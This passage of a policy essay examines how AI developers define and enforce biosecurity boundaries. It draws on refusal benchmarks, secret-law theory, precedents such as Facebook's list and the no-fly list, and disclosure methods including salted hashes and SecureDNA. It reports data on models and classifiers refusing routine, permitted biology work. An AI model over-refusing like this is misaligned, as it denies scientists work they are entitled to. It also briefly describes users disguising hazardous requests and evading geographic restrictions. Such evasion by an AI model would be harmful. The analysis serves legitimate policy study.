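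Despite all this, the models' average score on four general tests barely changed. It was 56.1% without filtering and 55.5% with the strongest filter, and some filtered models scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one. But three of the tests cover everyday physical reasoning, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing a plausible continuation of a situation. The fourth is a large collection of exam questions. The team separately checked the high-school and college biology questions in that collection, but left the virology and medical genomics sections out of this check because they overlapped with the hazardous knowledge it was trying to remove.

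That was a reasonable test of whether the filter damaged unrelated abilities. It can't show whether virologists would find the filtered model less useful, because it includes few of the questions they ask at work. A better test would use questions that practising biologists in the affected fields had recently asked and that experts had confirmed were permitted.

A filter can be made more selective with little loss of safety. Using both stages throughout training gave an average score of 30.5% on the team's tests of proxy knowledge, compared with 29.9% for the strongest filter and 39.7% with no filter.

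### Easy questions and professional work

How often models overblock depends on what users ask for. BioTIER includes 144 harmless prompts that a model should always answer. SecureBio reports that nearly all of the 52 models answered almost all of them, and that the lowest score was 75%. Models let risky requests through much more often than they refused harmless ones. Even the strictest model that anyone can download refused fewer than half of the 398 requests that models should decline for the general public.

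BioTIER probably understates the problems at the boundary itself. Marshall and colleagues included only prompts on which their expert reviewers reached a consensus, so the test omits the questions on which experts disagree, and a vague rule works worst on those questions.

Tests closer to professional work produced different results. Applied Scientific asked 19 models for help with protein design, using sets of three requests that differed only in the target protein. When the target was a human protein with no known security concern, refusal rates ranged from 0% to 91.5%. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), the study behind LatchBio's 16 set-ups, gave AI agents 61 routine research tasks that were adapted from published papers and required several steps of work with attached data.

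| Test | What users ask for | Harmless or routine requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | Answers to harmless questions, including some close to the boundary | 0% to 25%, 52 models |
| Applied Scientific | Designs and methods involving ordinary human proteins | 0% to 91.5%, 19 models |
| Wintermute and colleagues | Multi-step analyses adapted from published papers | 7% to 74%, 16 set-ups |

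A student who asks for an explanation will therefore usually get one, but a scientist who asks for help with work may not. Companies that would presumably benefit from fewer refusals ran the last two tests. Wintermute and colleagues also say a developer could reasonably refuse some of their routine tasks. Still, journals had already published the methods.

Long tasks also give a guard more chances to interrupt. If it wrongly blocks 2% of steps at random, an agent has about a 67% chance of finishing a 20-step task.

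Many of these refusals seem to come from safeguards reacting to technical vocabulary. GPT-5.5's separate safety filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model could process them, and the model itself refused only another 4%. Set-ups that refused more routine tasks also refused more of the 46 tasks with a concealed hazard (correlation 0.91), as one would expect if the filters were responding to technical vocabulary in both. The comparison is slightly biased against the filters, because the team wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine tasks were full of them.

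### Vagueness or caution?

Differences between developers suggest that vague boundaries are not the main reason models refuse harmless biology requests. The large companies all describe their biological boundaries in general terms, yet some of their models refuse almost no harmless requests and others refuse most of them. The companies may have more precise rules internally, but differences in how much risk they accept could also explain why refusal rates vary.

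Refusal rates can also change between versions of one company's model. Applied Scientific found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the requests about ordinary human proteins and that its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77%. Both versions refused every request about proteins from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. Of the 23 requests that only Opus 4.7 usually refused, 21 were about ordinary human proteins. Anthropic may have lowered a threshold, changed its rules or introduced a less accurate guard, but the refusals don't show which.

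Developers can stop most of the riskier requests without blocking this much harmless work. In the same test, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of requests about ordinary human proteins and 82% of requests about the most tightly controlled proteins. When Gemini 3.1 Pro became stricter about BioTIER's risky requests, SecureBio found that it didn't refuse more of the harmless ones. Neither developer published a detailed boundary to achieve this.

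### What a small error rate means

Anthropic's figures for wrongful blocks look much smaller than these. Its 2025 classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reports that the next generation wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fall of 87%.

These rates cover everything people ask Claude, including recipes, emails and code. If 1% of harmless questions were about biology and all the wrongful blocks fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean the guard blocked 5% of harmless biology questions. To show biologists how the guards affect them, Anthropic would have to publish a separate rate for biology, preferably broken down by field. The 0.05% rate also covers only one narrow guard on one model, not the much broader biology classifier that Anthropic later launched with Fable 5.

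Hazardous biology questions are so rare that even a guard with a low error rate mostly blocks legitimate ones. Suppose that users ask a million biology questions, of which 100 are hazardous. A guard that catches 98% of the hazardous questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will block 98 hazardous questions and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of the questions it blocks will be hazardous.

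This guard's mistakes would almost certainly be spread unevenly across biology. If they were spread evenly, a biologist who asked 20 questions a day would be wrongly blocked about once every ten working days. But if all 5,000 mistakes fell on the 20,000 questions about virology, a virologist would have one question in four wrongly blocked, and most other biologists would never notice the guard.

A developer should try to cut the error rate from 0.5% to 0.05% before asking biologists to accept 5,000 wrongful blocks. That would reduce the wrongful blocks to about 500 without letting through any more hazards. Accepting all 5,000 could still be reasonable, since at ten minutes each they would waste about 830 hours of users' time, a small loss if it prevents even a slight chance of a catastrophe. However, this calculation leaves out the research that scientists abandon or never start. Most of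 the 98 hazardous questions would also probably come from people who were curious or careless, and many of the others from people who would fail in the laboratory anyway.

### Complaints from scientists

Individual complaints show kinds of harm that an error rate misses, although they can't show how common wrongful blocks are, because people rarely post about questions that a chatbot answered. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, one user complained that researchers in small university laboratories often can't get business accounts, for administrative or financial reasons, and said that most life scientists pay for personal accounts. If the user is right, exemptions for vetted institutions will miss many of the people who need them.

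Another user couldn't get ChatGPT to check the spelling in a finished manuscript. Correcting spelling gives an author almost no new biological knowledge, whatever the subject. A more precise list of topics wouldn't prevent such blocks, and might even cause them if the manuscript's subject were on the list. The rule would also have to specify which kinds of help are hazardous.

Anthropic expected such complaints when it introduced its guards in May 2025. It called wrongful blocks "inevitable", predicted that they would affect only a narrow range of traffic, and promised to collect users' feedback and keep refining the guards. Public complaints about Fable 5 may have helped persuade it to rewrite that model's biology rules. People could tell that a school question about caterpillars had been wrongly blocked without seeing those rules, but mistakes in specialised fields are harder for outsiders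 to recognise.

### What clearer internal rules can fix

A developer can remove some wrongful blocks by giving its labellers and guards more exact instructions, as Anthropic did when it added explicit rules for harmless content to its early classifiers. It can also test its models against a standard that the public can't read. For example, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the new model Beam scored 64.6% on BioTIER's risky requests, second of 13 models. The report describes the benchmark's harmless prompts as a way to detect excessive refusal. Beam's developer could run both checks although the prompts are available only on request.

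Exact instructions don't help if the classifier applying them can't recognise what they describe. In LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a classifier called Shieldstral tended to give legitimate work higher risk scores than concealed threats. Lowering its cut-off to catch more threats therefore blocked more legitimate work, and no cut-off gave a good result. The only policy LatchBio describes giving Shieldstral was a single question asking whether to refuse the content on biosecurity grounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether detailed rules would have improved the ranking. One reason to doubt it is that Chen and colleagues' attempt to apply written rules to real training data slightly increased the model's hazardous knowledge.

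Some requests also can't be sorted correctly by content alone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that in the grey zone between clearly safe and clearly harmful requests, the danger depends on who is asking and why. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might type the same words. A precise rule would treat them the same way every time, which is more predictable than a vague rule, but it would still either refuse the researcher or answer the attacker.

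### What only publication could change

A virologist who has met several unexplained refusals may stop using the model for anything near the refused topics, including questions it would have answered. Suppose a guard wrongly blocks 100 of the permitted questions that virologists ask in a month, and they hold back another 1,000 because they can't tell where the line is. Perfecting the guard in secret would immediately unblock the 100, but the virologists wouldn't know they could ask the other 1,000. None of the refusal tests measures this effect, because they count only replies to questions that somebody asked.

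Publication would also let scientists plan. In Applied Scientific's tests, Anthropic's models refused 84% of enzyme-design requests and 10% of structure-prediction requests, although all the requests involved ordinary human proteins. A laboratory that knew this in advance could choose a different model before building its software around one that would refuse partway through the work. After a refusal, a biologist with a copy of the rules could tell whether it was a mistake or intended, which would matter to anyone who wanted to object.

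A broad notice could make avoidance worse, because a biologist who reads that virology is restricted may stop asking about permitted virology too. A detailed list of permitted topics would be more encouraging. But even a precise list won't help scientists predict refusals if the guard reacts to vocabulary instead of following the list. And if a developer added extra topics to its published list of restrictions to avoid giving attackers a guide, it might end up blocking those topics too.

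No study appears to have tested whether publishing a boundary reduces overblocking. SecureBio thinks a better definition of the line could probably ease the trade-off between refusing too much and too little, and its finding that wrongful refusals cluster near the line somewhat supports that view. But BioTIER compares models and doesn't test published rules against unpublished ones. Comparing developers that publish a lot with those that publish little wouldn't settle the question either, because they also differ in their models, users and tolerance for risk.

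A developer could test whether seeing a written boundary helps legitimate biologists with a fairly simple trial. It would show its boundary to a randomly chosen half of a group of biologists it had already vetted, and keep the guard the same for everyone. If those who had read the boundary asked more permitted questions near the line, were blocked less often or reported more genuine mistakes, the difference would be due to reading it. The developer could run the trial without publishing the boundary.

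## Whether people can contest rules they cannot read

Some supporters of publication would object to a secret boundary even if a trial found that reading the boundary made no difference to biologists' work. They think people are entitled to read the rules enforced against them. Lawyers and philosophers developed this objection with governments in mind, so it isn't obvious how much of it applies to a company that sells a chatbot.

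### What is wrong with a secret rule

In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964) imagined a king called Rex who wrote a code of law, promised to decide every case by it, and kept it secret. His subjects resented this. Fuller thought there were eight ways a ruler could fail to make law at all, and keeping the code secret was one of them. *Declaring Law* (2025) lists the eight matching requirements, which lawyers still argue about. For example, rules must be clear and possible to follow, and the government must announce them publicly.

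Fuller knew that few people read the law. He thought governments should publish it anyway, partly because the few who do read it influence everyone else. Publication also lets the public criticise the law and notice when officials ignore it. Later writers on secret law complain that secrecy removes much the same benefits.

One problem with rules people cannot read is the lack of fair notice. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, quotes the US Supreme Court's view that people who face an unclear limit on speech will "steer far wider" of it than if it were clearly marked. A virologist who stops asking permitted questions because the limit is unclear does the same. Celano, in *Publicity and the Rule of Law*, adds that it is generally unjust to blame or punish people for breaking a rule they could not have known.

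Keeping rules secret also removes a check on their arbitrary use. A driver stopped by the police can look up the law and argue that the officer broke it, but people can't show that an official broke a rule they haven't seen. Manes thinks officials also take more care over their rules when they expect outsiders to check them.

The public can't have an informed argument about a secret rule. Section 215 of the US PATRIOT Act let the government demand records relevant to an investigation, and a secret court interpreted this to cover the phone records of practically every American. Senators who knew about the interpretation could only hint at it, and in 2012 the Senate voted 54 to 37 against an amendment that would have made the government disclose such rulings. Congress passed similar amendments in 2015, after Edward Snowden leaked the interpretation. One of the act's original sponsors said he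 would not have voted to renew it in 2011 if he had known how the government was using it.

Rudesill's *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015) concluded that all three branches of the US government produce secret law. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he means "legal authorities that require compliance" but that the government withholds from the public. He proposes limiting secret law rather than abolishing it. In a 2016 brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, he suggests that the Justice Department could announce whenever it issues a secret opinion. He also wants Congress to see all secret law, and each secret law to expire or become public after a fairly short time, such as four years.

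Fuller also conceded, Manes notes, that "grim necessity" may sometimes force a government to keep a law secret, and a list that could help someone kill millions of people is a good candidate. But Manes thinks governments are too quick to say that publishing a rule would help people evade it. Publishing almost any rule would help people evade it, yet nearly every American police force publishes its policy on the use of force. He would accept this argument for secrecy only if the rule were especially easy to evade, if knowing it would actually help someone evade it, and if evasion would stop the government from doing its job at all.

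The risk that a published boundary will point attackers to dangerous ideas is a better reason for secrecy than the risk that it will help them find loopholes, because a developer can fix a loophole after it is discovered but can't make an attacker forget an idea. However, this justifies hiding only the parts of the boundary that would teach an attacker something.

### A company is not a government

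The requirement that rules be public usually applies to the state. *Rule of Law a Basic Account* defines it as a condition on coercion. People must be able to learn the rules that officials rely on when they use force, and officials must explain how they applied those rules if someone reasonably asks. A chatbot that won't discuss a virus doesn't coerce anyone. The user can try another model or read a textbook, and a bookshop doesn't owe its customers an explanation for the books it doesn't stock.

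The complaint about fair notice is therefore weak when a model only refuses a question. It is much stronger if the developer closes the user's account or reports the user to the police, because the developer is then treating the question as misconduct. Celano's point about blame seems to hold equally well when a company does the blaming.

The answer also depends on the government's role in shaping the rules. A company that copies a public control list adds little secrecy, since anyone can read the original. If a law told developers to prevent biological misuse and left the details to them, citizens could still argue about the law. But if officials privately told developers which topics to block, the government would be limiting what people can learn from these models through a rule they couldn't read. That would be very close to Rudesill's secret law, even though a company's software enforced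 it.

Biologists will also have a stronger complaint if a few models become standard research tools. Suppose three models each wrongly refuse 20% of permitted virology questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse the same question less than 1% of the time. If all three developers use the same mistaken definition, that could rise to 20%. The shared definition that Marshall and colleagues want would stop attackers from switching to a more permissive model, but it would also stop biologists from doing so. Developers therefore have more reason to let outsiders see the definition as they agree on it more closely.

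Manes suggests five tests for judging how objectionable a particular secret law is. Most of them transfer easily to a company.

| Test | Secrecy is harder to defend when | A developer's hidden boundary |
|---|---|---|
| External effects | The rule affects the public directly | It affects every user who asks about biology. |
| Novelty | People couldn't have guessed the rule from what is public | A virologist would expect a block on weapons, but perhaps not on routine laboratory work. |
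| Granularity | The public version is too general to be useful | The large companies mostly publish a general aim or broad categories. |
| Duration | The secrecy has no end date | Some topics might stay sensitive for decades. |
| Depth | Very few people have seen the rule | A few invited testers see more than the public does. |

A developer could do better on granularity and duration without naming any obscure topic. For example, it could publish narrower categories and promise to reconsider each secret entry every two years.

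### One rule for the public and another for officials

The legal theorist Dan-Cohen (1984) offers a possible compromise in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*. He distinguishes conduct rules, which guide the public's behavior, from decision rules, which guide how officials treat people. He takes an example from Jeremy Bentham, who treated "let no man steal" and an order to judges to hang convicted thieves as two separate laws.

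Dan-Cohen imagines the public and the officials in two soundproof rooms, so that each group hears only its own rules. He uses this to resolve an old dispute about duress, the defence that someone committed a crime because of a threat. Lawmakers want people to resist threats but also want judges to show mercy to those who give in. If the public learns of this mercy, some people may give in more easily. With soundproof rooms, lawmakers could tell the public that the crime is always forbidden and tell judges not to punish people who acted under duress.

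Real societies have some of this separation. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes how judges might declare that ignorance of the law is no excuse, while excusing some ignorant defendants in language that only lawyers would understand. According to its abstract, Dan-Cohen's article concludes that sending the two groups different messages is compatible with the rule of law but still raises moral dilemmas.

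An AI developer could divide its boundary in the same way. It would publish its conduct rules, so that users could learn which kinds of biology the model will help with and which it won't. The decision rules, which contain the term lists, cut-offs, labelled examples and narrow topics that its guards and reviewers use, would be withheld.

This would give users fair notice only if the hidden rules were no stricter than the public ones. In the duress example, the hidden rules are more lenient, and Dan-Cohen points out that people are unlikely to complain about escaping a punishment they expected. But AI guards are often too strict, as their refusals of routine biology show. A scientist can follow the public rule exactly and still be blocked, which makes the public rule misleading.

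A developer could let users contest hidden rules by promising to refuse only what its public rules prohibit. Any other refusal would count as a mistake, and the user could report it without knowing which hidden term or cut-off caused it. The developer could still keep some leniency secret, such as a policy of overlooking a user's first few prohibited questions.

The public can contest less if a company publishes only its conduct rules. Biologists could object that a category is too broad, but they couldn't challenge a bad judgement they couldn't see about a narrow topic within it. Someone outside the company would have to read the hidden rules in confidence to challenge that judgement.

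Showing the hidden rules to vetted scientists wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Celano imagines a government that sends every citizen the law in a sealed envelope. Each citizen knows the law, but he thinks it still isn't public, because public law has to be common knowledge, meaning everyone also knows that everyone else knows it. Scientists who had each signed a confidentiality agreement would be in a similar position. They could plan their own work around the rules, but they couldn't quote them in an article or organise a public complaint.

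Dan-Cohen admits in a footnote that people might guess the decision rules from the pattern of decisions, even if soundproof rooms kept them from hearing the rules. Users can similarly infer from a chatbot's refusals which broad categories it restricts.

### Facebook's list of dangerous organisations

Facebook has published a general rule while hiding the details. In 2012 it banned organisations with a record of terrorism or violent crime, and it later restricted what other users could say about them. By 2021 its list had more than 4,000 entries, according to The Intercept's *Revealed*. Users could lose a post or an account for praising someone on the list, but they couldn't look up who was on it. Facebook also gave its moderators definitions of words such as "praise", while the public saw only a few examples.

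The company said that publishing the list would endanger its employees and help banned groups get around the rules, and it also mentioned legal risk. It gave The Intercept no information about any specific threat to its staff. Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its content decisions, recommended several times that it publish the list.

In October 2021 The Intercept published a leaked copy of Facebook's list with minor redactions. Nearly 1,000 of the entries came from a US Treasury sanctions list, some with passport numbers that Facebook had apparently copied. The leaked list also included an Iranian tractor manufacturer, more than 200 musical acts and a 14-year-old child soldier who was already dead.

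Experts who read the list argued that Facebook was harshest on discussion of Muslim, Middle Eastern and South Asian groups and much gentler with mostly white American militias. Facebook denied giving right-wing groups special treatment and said its top tiers included more than 250 white supremacist organisations. The EFF, a digital-rights group, worried about people who need to discuss organisations that play a major part in their governments. Outsiders could examine these questions properly only because the list had leaked.

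The leak also showed how a company's rules can get mixed up with a government's. Just Security's *So What Does Facebook Take Down* argues that Facebook must acknowledge its listing decisions as its own before it can address the harm they do. Similarly, a biologist could be unsure whether to complain to an AI developer or to the government whose list the developer had copied.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, didn't respond to the leak by publishing the list officially. In 2023 it relaxed its rules to allow more political discussion of listed groups. In March 2024 the Oversight Board was still asking Meta to explain how it adds names and to say how many are in each tier.

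No public study appears to have measured whether banned groups evaded Facebook's rules more often after its list leaked, so the leak can't show that publication was harmless. But Facebook had a weaker case for secrecy than an AI developer has. A banned group usually learns of its ban when its page disappears, and many of the names were already on a public list. Ordinary users also couldn't follow a rule against praising listed people without knowing who they were. With a list of biological topics, however, an attacker could learn something new, and a biologist could follow a good public description of permitted work without seeing every forbidden topic.

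### The no-fly list

American courts have considered how much the government must tell people affected by the No-Fly List, a secret list that bars people from flying in US airspace. For years the government disclosed only that it put people on its terrorist watch lists on "reasonable suspicion", without saying what they had to be suspected of. The detailed rules for these lists became public only when someone leaked them in July 2014.

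Manes describes a Stanford graduate student who ended up on the No-Fly List because an FBI agent misunderstood a form. The government fought her in court for years, through two appeals. An error like this could also happen under public rules, but when the rules are secret, it is much harder for the victim to show that officials broke them.

In *Latif v. Holder*, a group of Americans who had been unable to fly challenged how the government handled their complaints. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the government had violated their constitutional right to due process by not telling them that they were on the No Fly List or why. The government then began telling US citizens and permanent residents who complained whether they were on the list. Those who were could also get an unclassified summary of the reasons, as far as national security allowed.

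The lawsuit also led the government to disclose its general criteria for the No-Fly List, although Manes says the government still refused to release the details. In 2019, in *Kashem v. Barr*, an appeals court accepted the new procedures for the remaining plaintiffs and rejected their claim that the criteria were too vague. Someone on the list can learn their status, the general criteria and perhaps a summary of the reasons, but not all the evidence or the full rules.

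In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government had taken him off the No Fly List, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back on for the same reasons. Similarly, if an AI developer unblocks a biologist's question after a complaint without saying whether the rule has changed, the biologist can't tell whether the same question will be blocked again.

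The constitutional right to due process binds governments, not private developers, and losing the ability to fly is far worse than losing an answer from a chatbot. But a developer could easily adopt a similar process. It could tell users that it has blocked a question, name the broad category, and let them appeal to a reviewer who has read the full rules. The reviewer could correct a mistake without revealing the specific rule behind it.

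### What the law asks of developers

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires something similar from social networks and other companies that host users' content. If a company removes a post or suspends an account for breaking the law or its terms of service, it must normally give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, whether software was involved, which law or term the user broke, and how to challenge the decision.

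This duty doesn't clearly cover a chatbot's refusal, because the chatbot is declining to write something rather than removing what a user posted. The act is still a useful comparison because it requires a company to give people enough information to contest a decision, without requiring it to publish its whole enforcement manual.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow that framework. It doesn't require them to publish a list of withheld topics or explain individual refusals.

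Developers may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The requirement to describe redactions is similar to Rudesill's proposal that the government announce its secret opinions. It also helps outsiders tell whether a company is withholding information because of attackers or competitors, since the company has to give a reason.

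But the duty to explain applies only to material that a developer removes from a document it has to publish. If the developer never put its list of withheld biological topics in the framework, it has no redaction to explain. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to state in the framework whether such a list exists, why it is secret and when they will next review it.

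## Ways to publish part of the boundary

Partial disclosure means publishing part of a hazard boundary, such as a developer's list of withheld topics, or showing it only to some readers. Developers already do this in several ways, and people working on DNA screening and biological data have built or proposed others.

### Broad categories

The most common approach is to name the restricted fields and keep the details private. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it announced the rewritten biology classifier for Fable 5 but didn't publish the new rules. It said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development because fields such as virology remained restricted.

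A diagram in the announcement is more informative than the names of the fields. It sorts requests into four groups: clearly harmless, very likely harmless, dual-use and clearly harmful. The classifier blocks the last two groups and, as a safety margin, some of the very likely harmless requests. A biologist can learn from this that Anthropic deliberately blocks some questions it doesn't think are dangerous.

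An attacker learns almost nothing from the names of such familiar fields. However, when a public rule's details are secret, outsiders can't dispute those details. A virologist can argue that restricting her whole field goes too far, but not that Anthropic has misjudged a topic within it.

### Safe lists

A safe list names the work a model will help with. The closest current equivalent is the list of approved uses in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which includes vaccine and diagnostic development, genomics, public-health work, biosafety and supervised teaching. But it applies only to vetted organisations, and each may do only what its approved application describes. The list also names purposes instead of topics, so a vaccine developer can't use it to tell whether the model will help with a particular step.

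A safe list that is too complete reveals the withheld topics. In the earlier example, a developer withheld 40 of 500 topics, and the list of those 40 contained about 197 bits of information. If the developer published all 460 permitted topics, anyone could find the other 40 by elimination. If it published only 300, an attacker would face 200 unlisted topics, 160 of them harmless. Each unlisted topic would have a 20% chance of being withheld, up from 8%, and the attacker would have gained roughly 57 of the 197 bits.

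A developer should therefore leave many harmless topics off the list. Biologists would lose some certainty, but not much if the developer included the topics they ask about most.

If the developer treated a safe list as a promise, scientists could quote it to contest refusals. The promise would need an exception for disguised requests because, according to Anthropic, sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

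### Harmless examples near the line

Examples show how a developer applies its rules. Marshall and colleagues wrote close-to-boundary questions for BioTIER that would do this, but they share them only on request.

Publishing only permitted examples reveals less about the boundary than publishing both permitted and forbidden ones. If the police announce that they never stop anyone for driving at 45 km/h, drivers learn that the limit is at least 45, but not whether it is 50 or 90. If the police add that they always stop people driving at 52, drivers know the limit is between 45 and 52. A developer that published pairs of closely matched questions, one permitted and one forbidden, would likewise show attackers where the line runs between them.

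Even permitted examples could reveal which topics worry the developer's experts if too many of them came from those topics. The developer could avoid this by choosing examples from users' complaints across all of biology, so that the examples reflected what people ask about.

A developer could publish a few examples from its safety margin, which contains questions it blocks despite thinking them very likely harmless. An attacker would gain little from these examples, and biologists could use them to argue that the margin is too wide. Anthropic describes its margin but gives no examples of what falls inside it.

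### Trusted access

Tiered access gives vetted researchers answers that the public can't get. It matters most for AI models trained on biological sequences, because they have no notion of intent and can't refuse a request (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). In January 2026 the biosecurity organisation NTI proposed a tiered scheme for such tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which covers the risk level of each tool, the criteria for a legitimate user and ways to verify that someone meets them.

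Chatbot developers now run similar schemes. Anthropic used to vet exempted users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, complied with its policies and kept information secure. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life scientists access to models with looser biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the most capable of these models is available only to vetted organisations. It has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers more widely with safeguards that block or limit risky uses.

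On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The boundary lowered the score only slightly on that test, though it would probably lower it more on a test made up entirely of virology.

OpenAI has several access schemes. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to selected business customers in April 2026. The company opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The scheme with the list of approved uses covers OpenAI's ordinary models. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access for government partners and vetted developers of biological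 defences. The company admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

To join the scheme for ordinary models, an applicant must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and must have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. They must also describe on the form the organisation's controls on insiders, including a named person who watches for misuse. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. A large university could probably meet these requirements, but a scientist working alone could not.

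Vetting can also fail. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, relaying a New York Times report, describes users who evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off without knowing whether they meant harm. Identity checks would be even less useful against a trusted insider, such as the army scientist whom the US Justice Department blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. To limit the damage, Marshall and colleagues would keep restrictions on the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins even for verified researchers.

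These schemes give scientists more answers, but not necessarily more say in where the boundary is set. OpenAI's terms let it suspend access "in its sole discretion", so a researcher who loses access has little basis for an appeal. A looser boundary can also be as secret as a strict one. By contrast, the controlled release of Microsoft's DNA-screening data lets approved scientists read the sensitive material itself. A developer could show its list to vetted biologists in the same way and ask them to find mistakes.

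### Error rates and independent tests

A developer can report how well its guard works without revealing the rules. Anthropic says that in its own tests the August update cut biology-related blocks on Fable 5 by about 85%. That figure doesn't show how often the guard makes mistakes.

Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, and the new one still blocks 150 of them and releases only harmless ones. If 100 of the original 1,000 were dual-use or harmful, then 50 of the remaining blocks are mistakes or part of the safety margin. If only 10 were dual-use or harmful, that number rises to 140, and Anthropic's figure is consistent with both cases.

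An independent tester who had read the rules could measure how often the guard blocks permitted questions in each field of biology, and how often it lets hazardous ones through. If the tester asked 300 permitted questions in one field and the guard blocked none, we could be 95% confident that it blocks fewer than about 1% of such questions. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions, again with none blocked.

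The developer could publish the number of wrongful blocks in each field. Those figures mostly reveal which fields are close to the boundary, and users can find that out anyway. A virologist could then show that most of the wrongful blocks are in her field, without seeing any rule. For missed hazards, the developer should publish only an overall rate, because figures for each field would show attackers where the guard is weakest.

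Several outside groups already measure refusals, but they can't read the developers' rules, so they have to decide for themselves which questions a model should answer. Independent assessment of biological danger is also patchy. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic gave outsiders a nearly final version of that model to assess risks such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks.

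### Release after a delay

A developer could keep an entry secret until a set date or event. With a fixed date, the entry could become public while it is still dangerous, because a biological weakness can outlast the kind of disclosure deadline used for software flaws.

Tying the release to an event, such as wide use of a good vaccine or the topic's appearance on an official list, is safer. But the developer would judge whether the event had happened, and could put off the release forever. Regular reviews would limit this if the developer had to give a reason for every delay.

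Attackers gain from a delayed release only if the information is still useful to them. A scientist who learns years later that a block was unjustified can't use that to help her project, but she can use the case to argue against similar rules still in force.

### Hashes and salts

Cryptography offers ways to prove something about a secret list without showing it. Most of them use a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text.

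A developer might therefore consider publishing a hash of each withheld topic. A biologist could hash the name of her own topic and check for a match, while everyone else would see only meaningless strings.

This would fail because an attacker can hash guesses. The names of biological topics are short phrases made from a known vocabulary, and the indexes of a few hundred textbooks might supply a million candidates. At a billion hashes a second, trying them all takes

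1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.001 seconds.

The attacker would need one millisecond to recover every topic whose exact wording was among the candidates, so publishing the hashes would be almost the same as publishing the list.

The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the developer adds to the text before hashing it. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Trying them all for a single phrase, at a billion a second, would take about 10²² years. But without the salt, the biologist can't check whether her topic is on the list either.

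It can prove that nobody has changed the list:

1. The developer writes its list, picks a random salt, hashes the two together and publishes the result with the date.
2. It keeps the list and the salt secret.
3. Later, it gives both to an auditor, a court or the public.
4. They repeat the calculation. If the result matches the published hash, the list is the one the developer had on that date. If anyone has altered a single word, the result won't match.

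Websites that store hashed passwords usually keep the salt next to the hash, but here the salt has to stay secret until step 3. The developer could also hash each entry separately, with its own salt, and reveal one entry to a reviewer without exposing the rest. If every entry had the same salt, revealing one entry and its salt would let the reviewer test guesses about all the others.

If a developer publishes only a hash of its list, the public learns that the list exists and when it changed, but an attacker learns nothing about its contents. Security researchers use the same technique to prove when they wrote an unpublished report. The hash mainly helps scientists by preventing the developer from secretly rewriting its rules after a complaint and claiming they had always been that way. But it doesn't show that the list is sensible or that the guard follows it.

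### SecureDNA

Companies that make DNA need to check orders against a hidden list, which a salted hash doesn't allow. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that does this. It keeps the database of hazards private, as well as customers' orders, which may be trade secrets.

The company and the database have to hash sequences the same way to compare them. If both had the secret needed for the hashing, either could try every possible sequence. A stretch of 30 DNA letters has 4³⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A thousand computers, each computing a billion hashes a second, could try them all in about two weeks.

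SecureDNA gives the secret to another party, called a keyserver, which computes the hashes without seeing what it is hashing:

1. Experts choose the hazardous sequences. The system cuts them into short pieces, adds likely variants, and stores only the hash of each piece in the database.
2. When a customer places an order, the DNA company's software cuts it into pieces of the same lengths.
3. The software turns each piece into a number, x, and disguises it by raising it to a random power, r. It sends the result, xʳ, to the keyserver.
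4. The keyserver raises this to its own secret power, k, and sends back xʳᵏ. It never sees x.
5. The software undoes r, which leaves xᵏ. This is the hash of the piece, and the company has obtained it without learning k.
6. The software sends the hash to the database, which looks for a match and replies that the order is accepted, denied or needs attention.

(The powers in steps 3 to 5 are one standard way of doing this. They use a special kind of arithmetic in which nobody can work out the power from the result.)

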